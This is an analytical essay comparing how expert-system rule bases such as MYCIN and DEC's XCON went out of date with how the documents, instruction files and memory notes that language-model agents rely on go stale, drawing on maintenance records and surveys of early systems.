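# What the decay of expert-system knowledge bases predicts for AI agents that rely on retrieved documents

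## Rule bases, retrieved documents and how each goes out of date

An expert system is a program that gives advice or makes decisions by applying if-then rules taken from human experts. Expert systems dominated artificial intelligence in the 1980s, when companies and hospitals built them for narrow tasks such as choosing antibiotics or checking computer orders. Many fell out of use once their rules became costly to keep current. Today's language-model agents carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as search, file editing or a command line. Like expert systems, they depend on written material that somebody has to keep correct, in their case documents, instructions and notes. Whether the history of expert systems predicts what will happen to this material depends on what goes out of date in each case.

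### One rule at work

The usual teaching example is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. Its Rule 27, as printed in course notes from UT Austin, applies when an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen). There is then "suggestive evidence (.6)" that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

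MYCIN works backwards from the conclusion it needs. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules that conclude an identity, such as Rule 27, and then seeks a value for each of their conditions. In a sample consultation in lecture slides from MIT, the user enters that the identity is unknown, the shape is a rod and the stain is gram-negative. Two of Rule 27's three conditions now match. If the user adds that the organism is anaerobic, the rule fires and *Bacteroides* joins the list of candidates with a strength of 0.6. If the organism needs oxygen, the rule fails and the program tries others. MYCIN can also explain why it didn't use a rule. Another MIT lecture reproduces a printout on Rule 9, which would have identified *Neisseria*. The program never tried that rule because it requires a spherical organism, and MYCIN had already determined that the organism was not spherical.

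The rule is the only part of the program that concerns bacteria. The inference engine, the part that matches facts to conditions, would run just as well on rules about tax. The rules are kept separately in a knowledge base, the store of rules, facts or documents that a system draws on. The tutorial *Knowledge Based Systems Concepts Techniques Examples* (1985) summarized the idea as "Don't tell the program what to do, tell it what to know." *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explained the reason for separating rules from the program with the example of payroll software. An ordinary payroll program contains knowledge about tax, but its programmers have built that knowledge into the calculation, so anyone who wants tax advice from it has to recode it. With explicit rules, a knowledge engineer (a person who turns experts' knowledge into rules and maintains them) can change one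 rule without changing the program.

The design was thus chosen partly because it made rules easy to update, but only up to a point. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* explains that MYCIN's rules condense models of disease that appear nowhere in the rule base, so a person needs knowledge that a rule does not contain to alter it safely. Bobrow and colleagues made the related observation that most practical systems of the time held explicit knowledge but often did not make its limits explicit. If microbiologists moved some of the species that match Rule 27 into another genus, the rule would still fire as before, with the same certainty factor of 0.6.

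### How an agent gets its text

A language model stores what it learned in training as numerical weights. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică et al., 2025) contrasts this with older knowledge-based systems using two operations, "Tell" and "Ask". A user can tell a knowledge-based system a new fact, which stays in the knowledge base, and can ask it questions. A language model supports only "Ask". A fact typed into the prompt lasts only for that session, and retraining the model is slow and expensive.

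Builders of agents keep changeable knowledge outside the model. The routines that agents need depend on tools, programming interfaces and organisational conventions, and *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) notes that these change faster than models are retrained. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a design for turning experienced practitioners' know-how into material for agents, likewise stores rules and constraints externally so that people can update them without changing the model. This arrangement keeps the expert-system division between knowledge base and inference engine, with a language model as the engine.

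An agent gets this outside text, its grounding, by three routes, one of which is search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds stored passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. *Expert Mind* (2026), an experimental system for the energy sector, applies RAG to interview transcripts, technical documents and recordings of experts thinking aloud. Meta (2026) has a similar aim for compliance reviews, where the most valuable knowledge "lives in people's heads". Both projects collect experts' knowledge, as knowledge engineers did, but without translating it into if-then rules.

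Coding agents also load an instruction file, typically named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. Red Hat (2026) compares it to a README for coding agents that explains how to install the project, which tools to use and where the tests are. Engineers at Microsoft (2026) pair it with "skills", separate files that give the exact steps for one kind of task. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that CLAUDE.md is given to the model as context, not as enforced configuration. The model reads the file along with the rest of its prompt and may depart from any line in it, whereas MYCIN's inference engine could not depart from its rules.

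The remaining route is agent memory, the notes that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. Agents increasingly store conclusions so that they do not have to work them out again from the full history. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) explains that this creates a maintenance problem, because correcting a source fact does not correct the conclusions that the agent drew from it.

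An outdated document does harm only when a search retrieves it, whereas an outdated line in an instruction file is present in every session. A note in agent memory may never have been read by a person.

### Four faults that look alike

People tend to call any bad text in a knowledge base "outdated", using the word for several different faults, only one of which is caused by the passage of time.

Text is stale if it was correct when written but a later change in the world or the code made it wrong. UT Austin slides on repository memory give an example. AGENTS.md contains an instruction for the agent to use a workaround that some code needs. A programmer then fixes the code and removes the workaround, but the instruction stays in AGENTS.md.

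Other text was wrong from the start. An agent may draw a faulty conclusion from correct facts and store it, and the note then needs repair although nothing in the world has changed. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* distinguishes such errors from staleness. In its test environment, only about a quarter of the conclusions that had depended on a corrected fact needed repair, so this dependence is a poor guide to what needs fixing.

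Two texts can also conflict while both are current. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on software written by agents, gives the example of a strict limit on response time alongside a requirement to encrypt every request, with no indication of which takes priority. Its example of missing text is a specification for a data store that covers storing and retrieving values but omits the requirement that they survive a crash.

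Each fault needs a different check. Careful review when a document is written can catch an error but not staleness, because the change has not happened yet. Comparing two documents exposes a conflict. An omission usually comes to light only when a task requires the missing fact. One fault can also become another. If a team adds a new policy without deleting the old one, it turns a stale text into a conflict. This is arguably an improvement, because a reader who finds both policies has some reason to investigate.

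Staleness is hardest to spot when the later event never mentions the earlier text. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, calls this an implicit conflict. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding which memories still hold, gives the example of a trip. A confirmed change of destination can invalidate a stored recommendation for the old destination, but a later conversation about train travel does not invalidate the itinerary, even though the topic is the same. Matching words will not distinguish these two cases.

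### What the history leads one to expect

If retrieved documents, instruction files and stored notes behave as rule bases did, four things should follow.

1. **Content goes out of date at a measurable rate.** Products, drugs and software interfaces change whether or not anybody edits the text about them. The growing gap, or drift, should be visible in counts such as the share of rules revised each year or of file references that no longer lead anywhere.
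2. **Change gets harder as the base grows.** Rules interact, and the possible interactions multiply faster than the rules do. A base of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, and one of 1,000 rules contains 499,500. Most pairs never meet in a real case, but a maintainer has to know which ones do.
3. **Upkeep rests on a few people and lapses when they leave.** The reasons behind a rule often exist only in the memory of the person who wrote it. Without an owner, a person or team responsible for keeping it correct, a rule may survive simply because nobody dares to remove it.
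4. **The system goes on acting on outdated content without warning.** An inference engine takes its rules as given. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) remarks that expert systems did not hallucinate, provided that their facts and rules were correct. Once a rule is stale, the same consistency produces a wrong conclusion with a flawless explanation attached.

These expectations can fail independently. A knowledge base may go out of date quickly but be easy to correct, or go out of date slowly when nobody who understands it remains. A knowledge base can also be costly to maintain and still succeed. Bobrow and colleagues judged that maintaining XCON, Digital Equipment Corporation's system for configuring computer orders, was expensive but well worth the money.

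### Who has drawn the comparison

Krentsel and colleagues come closest to stating the full problem. They want agents and their supervisors to keep "lessons", which are rules that link a class of failures to a fix meant to prevent them from recurring. Each lesson would include a diagnosis, evidence, a scope, an owner, triggers for review and tests of whether the fix still works. One example lesson doubles timeouts to hide a web service's slowness. It should be retired when the service recovers and should not be copied to a system that has to respond quickly.

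They then cite expert systems as a warning. Even knowledge bases written by experts grew inconsistent and costly to maintain, and their rules interacted unpredictably. In their view, agents make this worse by "generating candidate lessons faster than people can validate and reconcile them".

The historical half of this argument is thin. In a few sentences, it cites a 1977 paper by Edward Feigenbaum, a 1984 book on the MYCIN experiments and a 1995 article by Douglas Lenat on Cyc, a very large knowledge base. The first two appeared before most commercial expert systems had been in service long enough to decay. Krentsel and colleagues also present no measurements of a lesson database in use. They do propose a plausible, testable mechanism, which is that agents write lessons faster than people check them.

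Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, are a more technical precursor. These programs record the justification for each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when its justification fails. *PACMI* (2026) describes itself as a truth maintenance system for agent memory written in natural language. It differs mainly in giving each note a degree of validity that affects its rank in retrieval, where the older systems marked a belief as in or out. *PACMI* presents the connection to truth maintenance as new to the literature on agent memory, although *TRACE* had noted it a month earlier. Both papers are evidence that the old problem has returned in a recognisable form, but they do not show how common it is.

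Several other authors draw hopeful conclusions from the same history. They see the main obstacle as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the slow and expensive work of getting experts to articulate what they know and then encoding it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* blames the difficulty of turning written language into formal rules at scale, which computers could not do until recently. *BC Protocol* (2026) proposes a revival of knowledge engineering in which experts' reasoning stays in ordinary language. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) expects language models to lower the cost of maintaining skills as well as creating them. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and argues that if-then rules could never capture the part of expertise that matters most.

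What the decline of expert systems predicts for retrieved documents depends on why those systems failed. If they could not capture expertise in the first place, their decline is weak evidence about documents that a language model can read as they stand. If the cause was upkeep, text that is easy to produce could make the problem worse, because the same number of maintainers would have far more of it to maintain. Different systems may have failed for different reasons, and only records of particular systems can show how common each reason was.

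### Where the two kinds of system differ

Unlike MYCIN, which had only its rules, a language model has knowledge besides its grounding. It may therefore recognise that an instruction looks odd or old. But its grounding can also go out of date in a way that rule bases did not, because the model improves while the world stays the same. PostHog's *Read this before deleting your AGENTS.md* describes a setup assistant that often ended up in the wrong project because the company's scripts pointed it to the top folder by default. Once models had become good at working out a repository's structure, the company changed the assistant to use the models' recommendations.

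In a 2026 essay, the publisher Tim O'Reilly quotes the programmer Steve Yegge's description of skills as "a bet against the bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-coded knowledge. A skill becomes redundant once its content enters the training data. O'Reilly lists fresh information, such as current tool settings and fast-changing workflows, among the things that might keep their value. That is awkward for maintainers, because they would be left with the text that goes out of date soonest.

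An agent can also check a retrieved document by opening the code, running the command or searching for a newer policy, whereas MYCIN could only ask the doctor another question. But an agent won't necessarily do so, and *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* reports that agents rarely detect that an early step was wrong.

Finally, an agent can edit the text it relies on, which might relieve the few people who used to handle upkeep, though the evidence so far is modest. *SkillLens* (2026), which drew on a study of five people who develop or maintain skills, concludes that models can propose revisions and gather evidence but that developers still have to weigh the trade-offs. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, found that instruction files mostly grow, so editing them does not mean pruning them. An agent can correct a stale line as soon as it finds one, but it can also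 write a mistaken line that every later session will load.

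## The case history of XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

XCON was a rule-based program that worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University built the first version, called R1, and DEC used it regularly from January 1980. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that the knowledge base had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. They judged that the program performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

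### What the program did

DEC let customers choose from hundreds of cabinets, disk drives, controllers and cables, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders contained incompatible parts, and others left out parts the machine needed. Before XCON, technical editors checked the orders by hand. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), written from inside DEC, describes this check as a bottleneck that the company had repeatedly failed to automate with conventional programs.

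R1 took an order for a VAX-11/780, the first computer in DEC's VAX line, added any missing parts and drew diagrams showing technicians where everything went. McDermott (1980) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that the task required. The first was information about parts, stored in a database of more than 3,300 facts that covered 420 components with about eight relevant properties each. The second was knowledge of how parts fit together, such as the requirement for one master tape drive for every seven slave drives, and it was written as rules.

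R1 worked forwards from the order, whereas MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion. R1's working memory, a temporary store that every rule could read and alter, held descriptions of the parts and of everything assembled so far. On each cycle, the inference engine picked a rule whose conditions matched working memory and carried out its action. This altered working memory and so changed which rules matched next. McDermott sorted the rules into 84 "contexts", or small subtasks, such as assigning a power supply, and a rule could fire only while its context was active. Over 20 sample orders, R1 averaged 1,056 cycles and about two and a half minutes of computing time per order.

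In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked R1's output on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. By April 1980 they had checked more than 300 further configurations and rejected nine. But in wider use, between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, according to McDermott (1981) in *The Formative Years*. The causes fell fairly evenly into five classes: a wrong part description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, an error in the data entered, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. The first three are faults in the knowledge base, which implies that roughly a quarter of orders exposed one. McDermott blamed R1's inexperience, since it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. In the previous section's terms, these faults were mainly errors and omissions, not stale rules.

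The program improved. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page from Middlesex University. The page also gives estimated savings of $25 million a year, a second-hand figure that deserves some caution. But DEC seems to have thought the program worth having. By the time of Polit's article, the company was using XCON on orders for every VAX-11 system manufactured in the United States and had commissioned a companion program, XSEL, to help sales staff choose components.

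### From 250 rules to 6,200

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | After five months of work with experts | McDermott |
| Mid-1980 | about 500 | After a rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New functions and corrections | McDermott |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | DEC takes over maintenance | Polit |
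| 1983–84 | 2,500 | All US-made VAX-11 systems | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Successor under development | Soloway and colleagues |

The first expansion, from 250 rules to 750, surprised McDermott. He had guessed that the prototype contained half the knowledge it needed, but it turned out to contain a third. The experts could describe the normal course of the task well but were poor at listing exceptions on demand, and noticed an exception when they saw R1 get it wrong. McDermott then found the offending rule and asked what the expert would have done instead. In the simplest cases he copied the rule and added a condition to the copy. This "rule splitting", as he called it, was quick, but it left the knowledge base with families of rules that differed only in a condition or two.

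In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language, which took about four person-months. The new program could do slightly more than the old one with a third fewer rules. About 100 of the rules they dropped had only tested whether a subtask was finished, and another 50 had fetched information that the new language made available automatically. They removed about 150 more by merging duplicates and simplifying the method, and added 50 to provide new abilities and take over work from ordinary program code. This redundancy had built up in little more than a year. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a convoluted knowledge base that human maintainers find hard to read, and predicted that R1 would need more than one rewrite.

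By December 1980 R1 was back up to 850 rules. Of the 350 new rules, about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave R1 new functions: laying out the machine on a customer's floor, following special instructions from particular customers, and handling incomplete orders differently. The last of these arose from a complaint about R1 adding missing parts to orders, as McDermott had designed it to do. A factory that received an incomplete order assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams showed a machine that the factory was not yet going to build.

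Growth in a rule base is a poor measure of decay, because most of R1's early growth came from people asking a useful program to do more. McDermott also stressed how easy it was to add the new functions, with almost no change to the existing rules. This was an advantage, but it also meant that someone could extend R1 for a long time without having to reread those rules.

### How one edit breaks another rule

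In 1980, McDermott did not regard rule interactions as a serious problem. When a change had harmful side effects, they usually stayed within one context, and he wrote that such interactions "were rare". This is plausible given how R1's rules were grouped. Excluding the rules that printed the results, R1 had 666 rules, or about 221,000 possible pairs. Each context held about eight rules, so only about 2,400 of those pairs were in the same context. As a first approximation, a maintainer who changed a rule for power supplies had seven or eight others to think about.

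Even a small context could go wrong, however. Two real rules for power supplies, in shortened form, read as follows:

- Rule 2: If a module of any type is in the cabinet, there is space for its power supply and a supply is available, put the supply in the space.
- Rule 7: If a unibus adaptor is in the cabinet, there is space for its power supply, a supply is available and an H7101 regulator is available, put the supply and the regulator in the space.

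A unibus adaptor is one type of module, so both rules match when the cabinet contains one. Rule 7 has to fire first, because otherwise the adaptor gets no regulator. Neither rule states this order, which comes from a general convention in the inference engine. If one rule matches everything in working memory that another rule matches, plus something else, the engine treats it as a special case and fires it first. Rule 7 also matches the regulator, so it fires first. It then fills the space, and Rule 2 no longer applies.

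Suppose, as an invented example, that DEC brings out a cabinet in which every power supply needs a fan. A maintainer adds the condition "and a fan is available" to Rule 2, along with an instruction to install the fan. The edited rule works on ordinary modules. But Rule 7, which matches a regulator, is no longer a special case of Rule 2, because it doesn't match a fan. The engine therefore has to fall back on its other ways of breaking ties. The adaptor ends up without a regulator if Rule 2 fires first, or without a fan if Rule 7 does. The maintainer should have edited both rules and any others in the context that depended on the same convention.

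Rules in different contexts could also affect one another through working memory. One of R1's rules swaps the cable between two boxes for a ten-foot one and adds ten feet to the recorded length of the unibus, the shared connection that the cable extends. Other rules use the recorded length to decide whether the bus needs a repeater. If DEC replaced the cable with a fifteen-foot model, a maintainer might update the part number but overlook the ten feet that the rule adds. R1 would then choose the correct cable but record the bus as five feet shorter than it was, so on some orders it would leave out a repeater that the machine needed. Anyone investigating the missing repeater would naturally start with the repeater rules and find nothing wrong with them.

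A broken rule might also fail without warning. R1 left a context when no other rule in it matched, on the assumption that nothing more could be done there. If a bad edit kept a rule from matching, the result therefore looked the same as a finished subtask. Some rules also ran so rarely that a fault in them could go unnoticed for months. In McDermott's 20 sample orders, 31% of the rules fired on every order and 32% never fired.

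By 1987 the rule base was about eight times as large as in 1980, and the number of possible pairs of rules had grown about 65-fold. If contexts had stayed the same size, the number of pairs within them would have grown only about eightfold. Nobody needed to check all 19 million pairs, but the part number and the cable length show why checking one context was not always enough. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) note in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that rules in large systems usually carry no clear statement of their function. Rule 7 exists to make sure that adaptors get regulators, but a maintainer has to infer this from its conditions, and then infer which other rules rely on it.

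Yen and colleagues call maintaining XCON a "nightmare". They did not maintain it themselves and cite earlier work for their account, so the word is best read as a stronger paraphrase of what DEC's own people had reported.

### Sixty changed rules a week

If half of 6,200 rules changed every year, DEC's staff changed about 3,100 rules a year, or about 60 a week and 12 every working day. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, quote a DEC estimate of 40 to 50%, which would be 48 to 60 rules a week. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the estimate came from Judith Bachant, who also co-wrote the 1987 paper.

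The two figures also measure slightly different things. Soloway and colleagues counted rules that change, while Wright and colleagues wrote of changes in product knowledge. A count of changed rules could include corrections of old mistakes and edits made only to keep other rules working, as in the fan example. Some of the 3,100 changes may therefore have resulted from the rule base's structure rather than from outside events. That share is unknown, but it matters because only the changes caused by outside events measure how fast the knowledge went out of date.

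Evidence from a second company suggests that this outside share was large. Wright and colleagues built PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment for AT&T. They wrote its knowledge base in a different kind of language, which describes products and checks the descriptions for contradictions as it loads them. For some AT&T products, the rate of change still approached the rate reported for XCON. The changes came from the market, and the developers controlled neither their content nor their timing. Customers could not order a new product through PROSE until the program could handle it, so staff had to make the changes on the sales department's schedule, whether or not they had time to be careful.

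AT&T had a similar problem with documents that people read. Before PROSE, its staff copied information from engineering drawings into paper ordering guides and informal spreadsheets. These copies contained no interacting rules, but they still often became obsolete and inconsistent with the drawings.

In early 1980, an engineer named Vaidis Mongirdas corrected R1's part descriptions, and McDermott corrected the rules himself on monthly visits to DEC. The company then set up a group of 12: a manager, three people to collect data on parts, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to work on how other departments used it. Only one of the five maintainers had a strong background in artificial intelligence, and each needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. The staff numbers date from 1980 and the rate of 3,100 changes a year dates from 1987, so combining them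 gives only a sense of scale. At that rate, five people would each have had to make about 12 changes a week, on top of any new development.

Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system without it would quickly become obsolete. DEC's group took about a year, with a good deal of help from Carnegie-Mellon, to learn to maintain XCON on its own. When XSEL arrived, the group had no time for a second system, so DEC had to train more people. Each new maintainer spent about a year in training, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. This was a heavy investment, but it meant that the program did not depend for long on the person who had written it.

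DEC also had an unusually good way of finding errors. The former technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became R1's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before technicians used them. Anyone in that role who suspected a mistake filled out a form, which went to Mongirdas for diagnosis and then to a named part of the maintenance group. Technicians had to build a real machine from each diagram, so they would have found many of the errors the supervisor missed. These checks alerted DEC to outdated rules, which XCON's inference engine did not flag.

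### RIME and the second rewrite

By 1987, DEC was writing a successor to XCON in a new rule language called RIME. Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, describes the language as a programming methodology that helps knowledge engineers design and develop an expert system. DEC had hoped for a tool that would also help acquire the knowledge itself, but Bachant explains that this was premature. XCON ran every day and performed well, but people did not yet understand its task well enough to design such a tool. Part of RIME's purpose was to work out what the existing program was doing.

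DEC made the division of the rule base explicit. Product knowledge had become too complex for any one person to maintain, and Wright and colleagues credit the XCON project with ways of splitting the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. The split addressed this human limit as much as a fault in the program. R1's contexts had already divided the rules by subtask, but a maintainer who knew disk drives well would still have found rules about them in many contexts.

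The order of firing is harder to repair. Yen and colleagues' own language, CLASP, makes that order explicit. A rule calls a named operation, such as placing a power supply, and separate "methods" describe how to perform it in different situations. The programmer can declare which method takes precedence. In the example above, a declaration that the regulator method comes before the general one would still hold after someone added a fan to the general method. The adaptor would get its regulator, but it would lack a fan until the maintainer edited the regulator method too. That method would at least be easy to find, because both methods would carry the name of the same operation. Declaring precedence would not catch the wrong cable length. Yen and colleagues demonstrated their approach on a simple example, so its value for thousands of rules remained unproven.

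The 1987 assessment of RIME has a similar limit. Soloway and colleagues evaluated RIME's *potential* to make XCON easier to maintain while DEC was still writing the new version. Bachant, one of the three authors, also wrote the 1988 account of RIME. Such an evaluation can show that a design removes known causes of difficulty, but not that maintainers later spent less time on each change.

Later accounts do not settle the question. In 1993, Wright and colleagues wrote that DEC had needed to develop special techniques to make maintenance easier and more cost-effective, but they gave no figure for the saving. According to the Middlesex page, "expensive rewriting" was needed to restore the system's operation, which suggests that XCON had broken down. But the two accounts from the time of the rewrite both describe a working program, and they are better evidence on this point because Bachant was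 close to the system.

It is also doubtful that any rewrite could have solved the problem for good. The first one, in 1980, cut the rule base by a third. Seven years later, the rule base was 12 times as large as it had been after that rewrite, and DEC was rewriting it again. A clearer language makes each change easier, but it doesn't reduce the number of new products, and if it makes rules easier to add, the total may grow faster.

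### How far one company's record reaches

Most of what we know about XCON comes from people with a stake in it. McDermott built it, Polit worked at DEC, and Bachant developed its replacement. *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) presents a decade of lessons from members of DEC's expert-system team, and a Dennis O'Connor had been R1's principal sponsor at the company. These people had reasons to report success, so their admissions that the program was hard to maintain are fairly credible, although those promoting RIME also had a reason to stress the old version's faults.

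XCON was also unusual because it stayed in use. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its own program as "one of a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to have entered operation. Systems that companies abandoned as prototypes never had seven years to accumulate rules, and some may have failed for reasons unrelated to upkeep. DEC also had money, a close relationship with a university and a task in which errors were costly and easy to see. A company without these advantages might have abandoned a program that changed as quickly.

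Even as a single case, XCON shows that a knowledge base can need changes to half its rules every year and still be useful, provided that somebody pays for the changes. It also shows that good performance is weak evidence that a knowledge base is in good condition, because the maintenance group dealt with the growing difficulty before users could notice it. It is less certain that size caused the difficulty, because as XCON grew between 1980 and 1987, it also aged, covered more products and passed to new maintainers. The record of one system is not enough to separate these possible causes.

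The rate at which XCON's rules changed is the part of its history that applies most directly to documents that agents retrieve. New products would have made a plain-language guide to configuring VAX computers out of date about as fast as they did the rules. The effort each change required is less applicable, because much of it came from an unwritten order in which the rules fired. Retrieved documents have no firing order, although a change to one passage can still leave another wrong. XCON also can't show how often high upkeep costs led companies to abandon their systems, since DEC kept paying in these accounts. Measuring that requires a count across many companies, such as Gill's survey of early commercial systems.

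## Surveys of what became of the early expert systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced a group of commercial expert systems from the early and mid-1980s and found that companies stopped using most of them between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. The decline of expert systems is often attributed to the cost of keeping rules up to date, but Gill attributed it to management problems. The two explanations overlap, because one of those problems was that companies could not keep the people who had built the systems.

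### What Gill followed up and found

Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, located an important subset of the systems by telephone and collected detailed information on each one. The study's main strength is that the catalogue was compiled before anyone knew which systems would last, so the count includes those that later failed.

If a third of Gill's systems survived for five years and the losses were steady, about 20% of the remaining systems went out of use each year, and half were gone in a little over three years. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018), a guide to planning such projects, gives three to five years as the typical lifetime of a system that nobody maintains. The two figures are consistent, though the guide's figure is a rule of thumb and some of Gill's systems presumably had maintainers. Half of XCON's rules changed every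 year, so a system like it would not have lasted that long without upkeep. If the changes fell at random, only an eighth of its original rules would still have been current after three years.

According to Gill, the systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, companies could not retain their developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, and organisations' priorities shifted, not because the systems missed technical or economic targets.

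Other work helps to explain why users might reject a program that gave good answers. *Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996) examined systems from the same period and found significant relationships between their long-term use and how they had changed people's jobs. The results agreed with job-design theory, which suggests that people are more motivated to use a tool that gives them more control or makes their work less routine. *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (O'Keefe and Preece) observes that programs that imposed a fixed way of making decisions often failed because users looked for ways around them.

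"Management" is a loose label for these causes, and more enthusiastic executives would not necessarily have saved the systems. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) summarises a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont. The importance of the problem and the characteristics of the developers helped to explain success there, but support from managers did not.

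Most of the DuPont systems were very small and had a single developer, so one departure could leave nobody who understood a system. If each developer had, hypothetically, a one-in-five chance of leaving or changing jobs in any year, about two-thirds of the one-person systems would lose their developer within five years. With five developers per system and no replacements, about one system in seven would lose all of them in that time.

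### Whether stale rules were to blame

The more familiar explanation is that the rules were the main problem. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, writes that people came to see expert systems as a failed technology because they were brittle, could not learn and were expensive to build and maintain. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, companies that had bought software to automate expertise found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, which few other companies could afford. *AI memories*, a recollection by someone who dealt with the vendors in the 1980s, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules first among the technological reasons for the industry's failure.

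These accounts mainly explain why an industry failed rather than why a company stopped using a particular program. The best-known vendors sold "shells", inference engines without any rules. Senator explains that this was not a viable business because customers wanted programs that already contained the knowledge for their field, and acquiring that knowledge was the largest cost. A vendor could therefore go bankrupt while its customers kept using their programs.

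The people who founded these companies still disagreed about the causes thirty years later. In a meeting of expert-system pioneers transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), they variously blamed tools that customers found too complicated, early government money that gave a false idea of demand, and a shortage of good chief executives. Edward Feigenbaum recalled that the president of Fujitsu's laboratories had told him in 1987 that "it's too hard to get the knowledge".

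Paul Harmon, who had edited a newsletter on the industry, brought up maintenance, saying that a knowledge base passed on to another company would be out of date "within a year or two". When he agreed that the need for continual additions was a problem, the moderator asked "Who owns that?" and wondered why the vendors had not sold upgrades. These are memories, many from people explaining what had happened to their own firms, so they are better evidence of which problems existed than of how much each mattered.

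Gill's findings count against the version of the stale-rules account in which upkeep made the systems too expensive. If that version were right, one would expect missed economic targets to explain many of the failures, and Gill found that they did not. The findings are still consistent with a version in which the rules went out of date after the people who maintained them left. A program can meet every target at its launch, lose its developers two years later and then give worse advice each year as products and regulations change. Someone surveying the company would probably attribute the failure to staff turnover, even though the rules had decayed.

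Losing a maintainer harms an expert system when the subject changes and nobody edits the rules. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* gives the example of an expert whose departure has little effect on a project because knowledge in the field is very stable. Weitz (1990), in *Managing Expert Systems*, describes the opposite case, a program that diagnoses faults in a large machine. The manufacturer brings out new models, part numbers change, and new faults appear as the machines age. Weitz advises companies to decide at the planning stage who will own a system throughout its life.

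In a changing field, then, the loss of maintainers is how decay happens, not a rival explanation for it. This supports the expectation that upkeep depends on a few people and lapses when they leave. The same applies to agents, because an employee's departure can leave a policy document or an instruction file without a maintainer as easily as a rule.

Not all of the other causes Gill lists come from decay. Users who reject a program in its first month are not reacting to stale rules, although users who give up in its fourth year may be. A change of priorities can end a program whose rules are still correct. Disuse can also cause decay, since a company has little reason to update a program that nobody uses. To separate these cases, a researcher would need the dates when each system's developers left, its errors began to increase and people stopped using it, because a list of causes doesn't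 show which came first.

### Eight systems at Nokia

Nurminen and colleagues worked on eight expert systems that Nokia's research centre developed from the late 1980s, and looked back at them more than a decade later.

| System | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | Still in use, through a spin-off company founded in 1989 |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Full system only piloted; its user interface survives |
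| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Passed to an independent company in 1992; later use uncertain |
| CabCon | Configuring cables | Limited, mainly experimental use until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Wide use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | In use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding technical documents | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans for a bank | Possibly still in use |

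RFT fits the stale-rules account best. The developers collected design rules from experienced engineers so that less experienced staff could use them. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but keeping the rules up to date became a problem. The program was also written in Lisp, which tied it to an expensive workstation, and its automated designs were too rigid for engineers whose aims changed as they worked. CabCon's rules covered too few kinds of cable, which is a problem of omission rather than staleness, and users found its proposals awkward to correct by hand.

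Nokia's expert system DXCON fell out of use for a commercial reason rather than because its knowledge base decayed. Staff used it to configure several hundred deliveries, even though the design rules for telephone exchanges changed frequently. Nokia stopped using it when the market for fixed telephone exchanges became less important to the company.

MATIAS contained a few thousand if-then rules about Finnish farm loans. Most of this knowledge already existed in documents on loan policies and regulations, so the rules were largely a second copy that someone had to keep consistent with the documents. The size of the rule base made it hard to check and maintain. An agent that reads the policy documents directly needs no such copy, but someone still has to update the documents.

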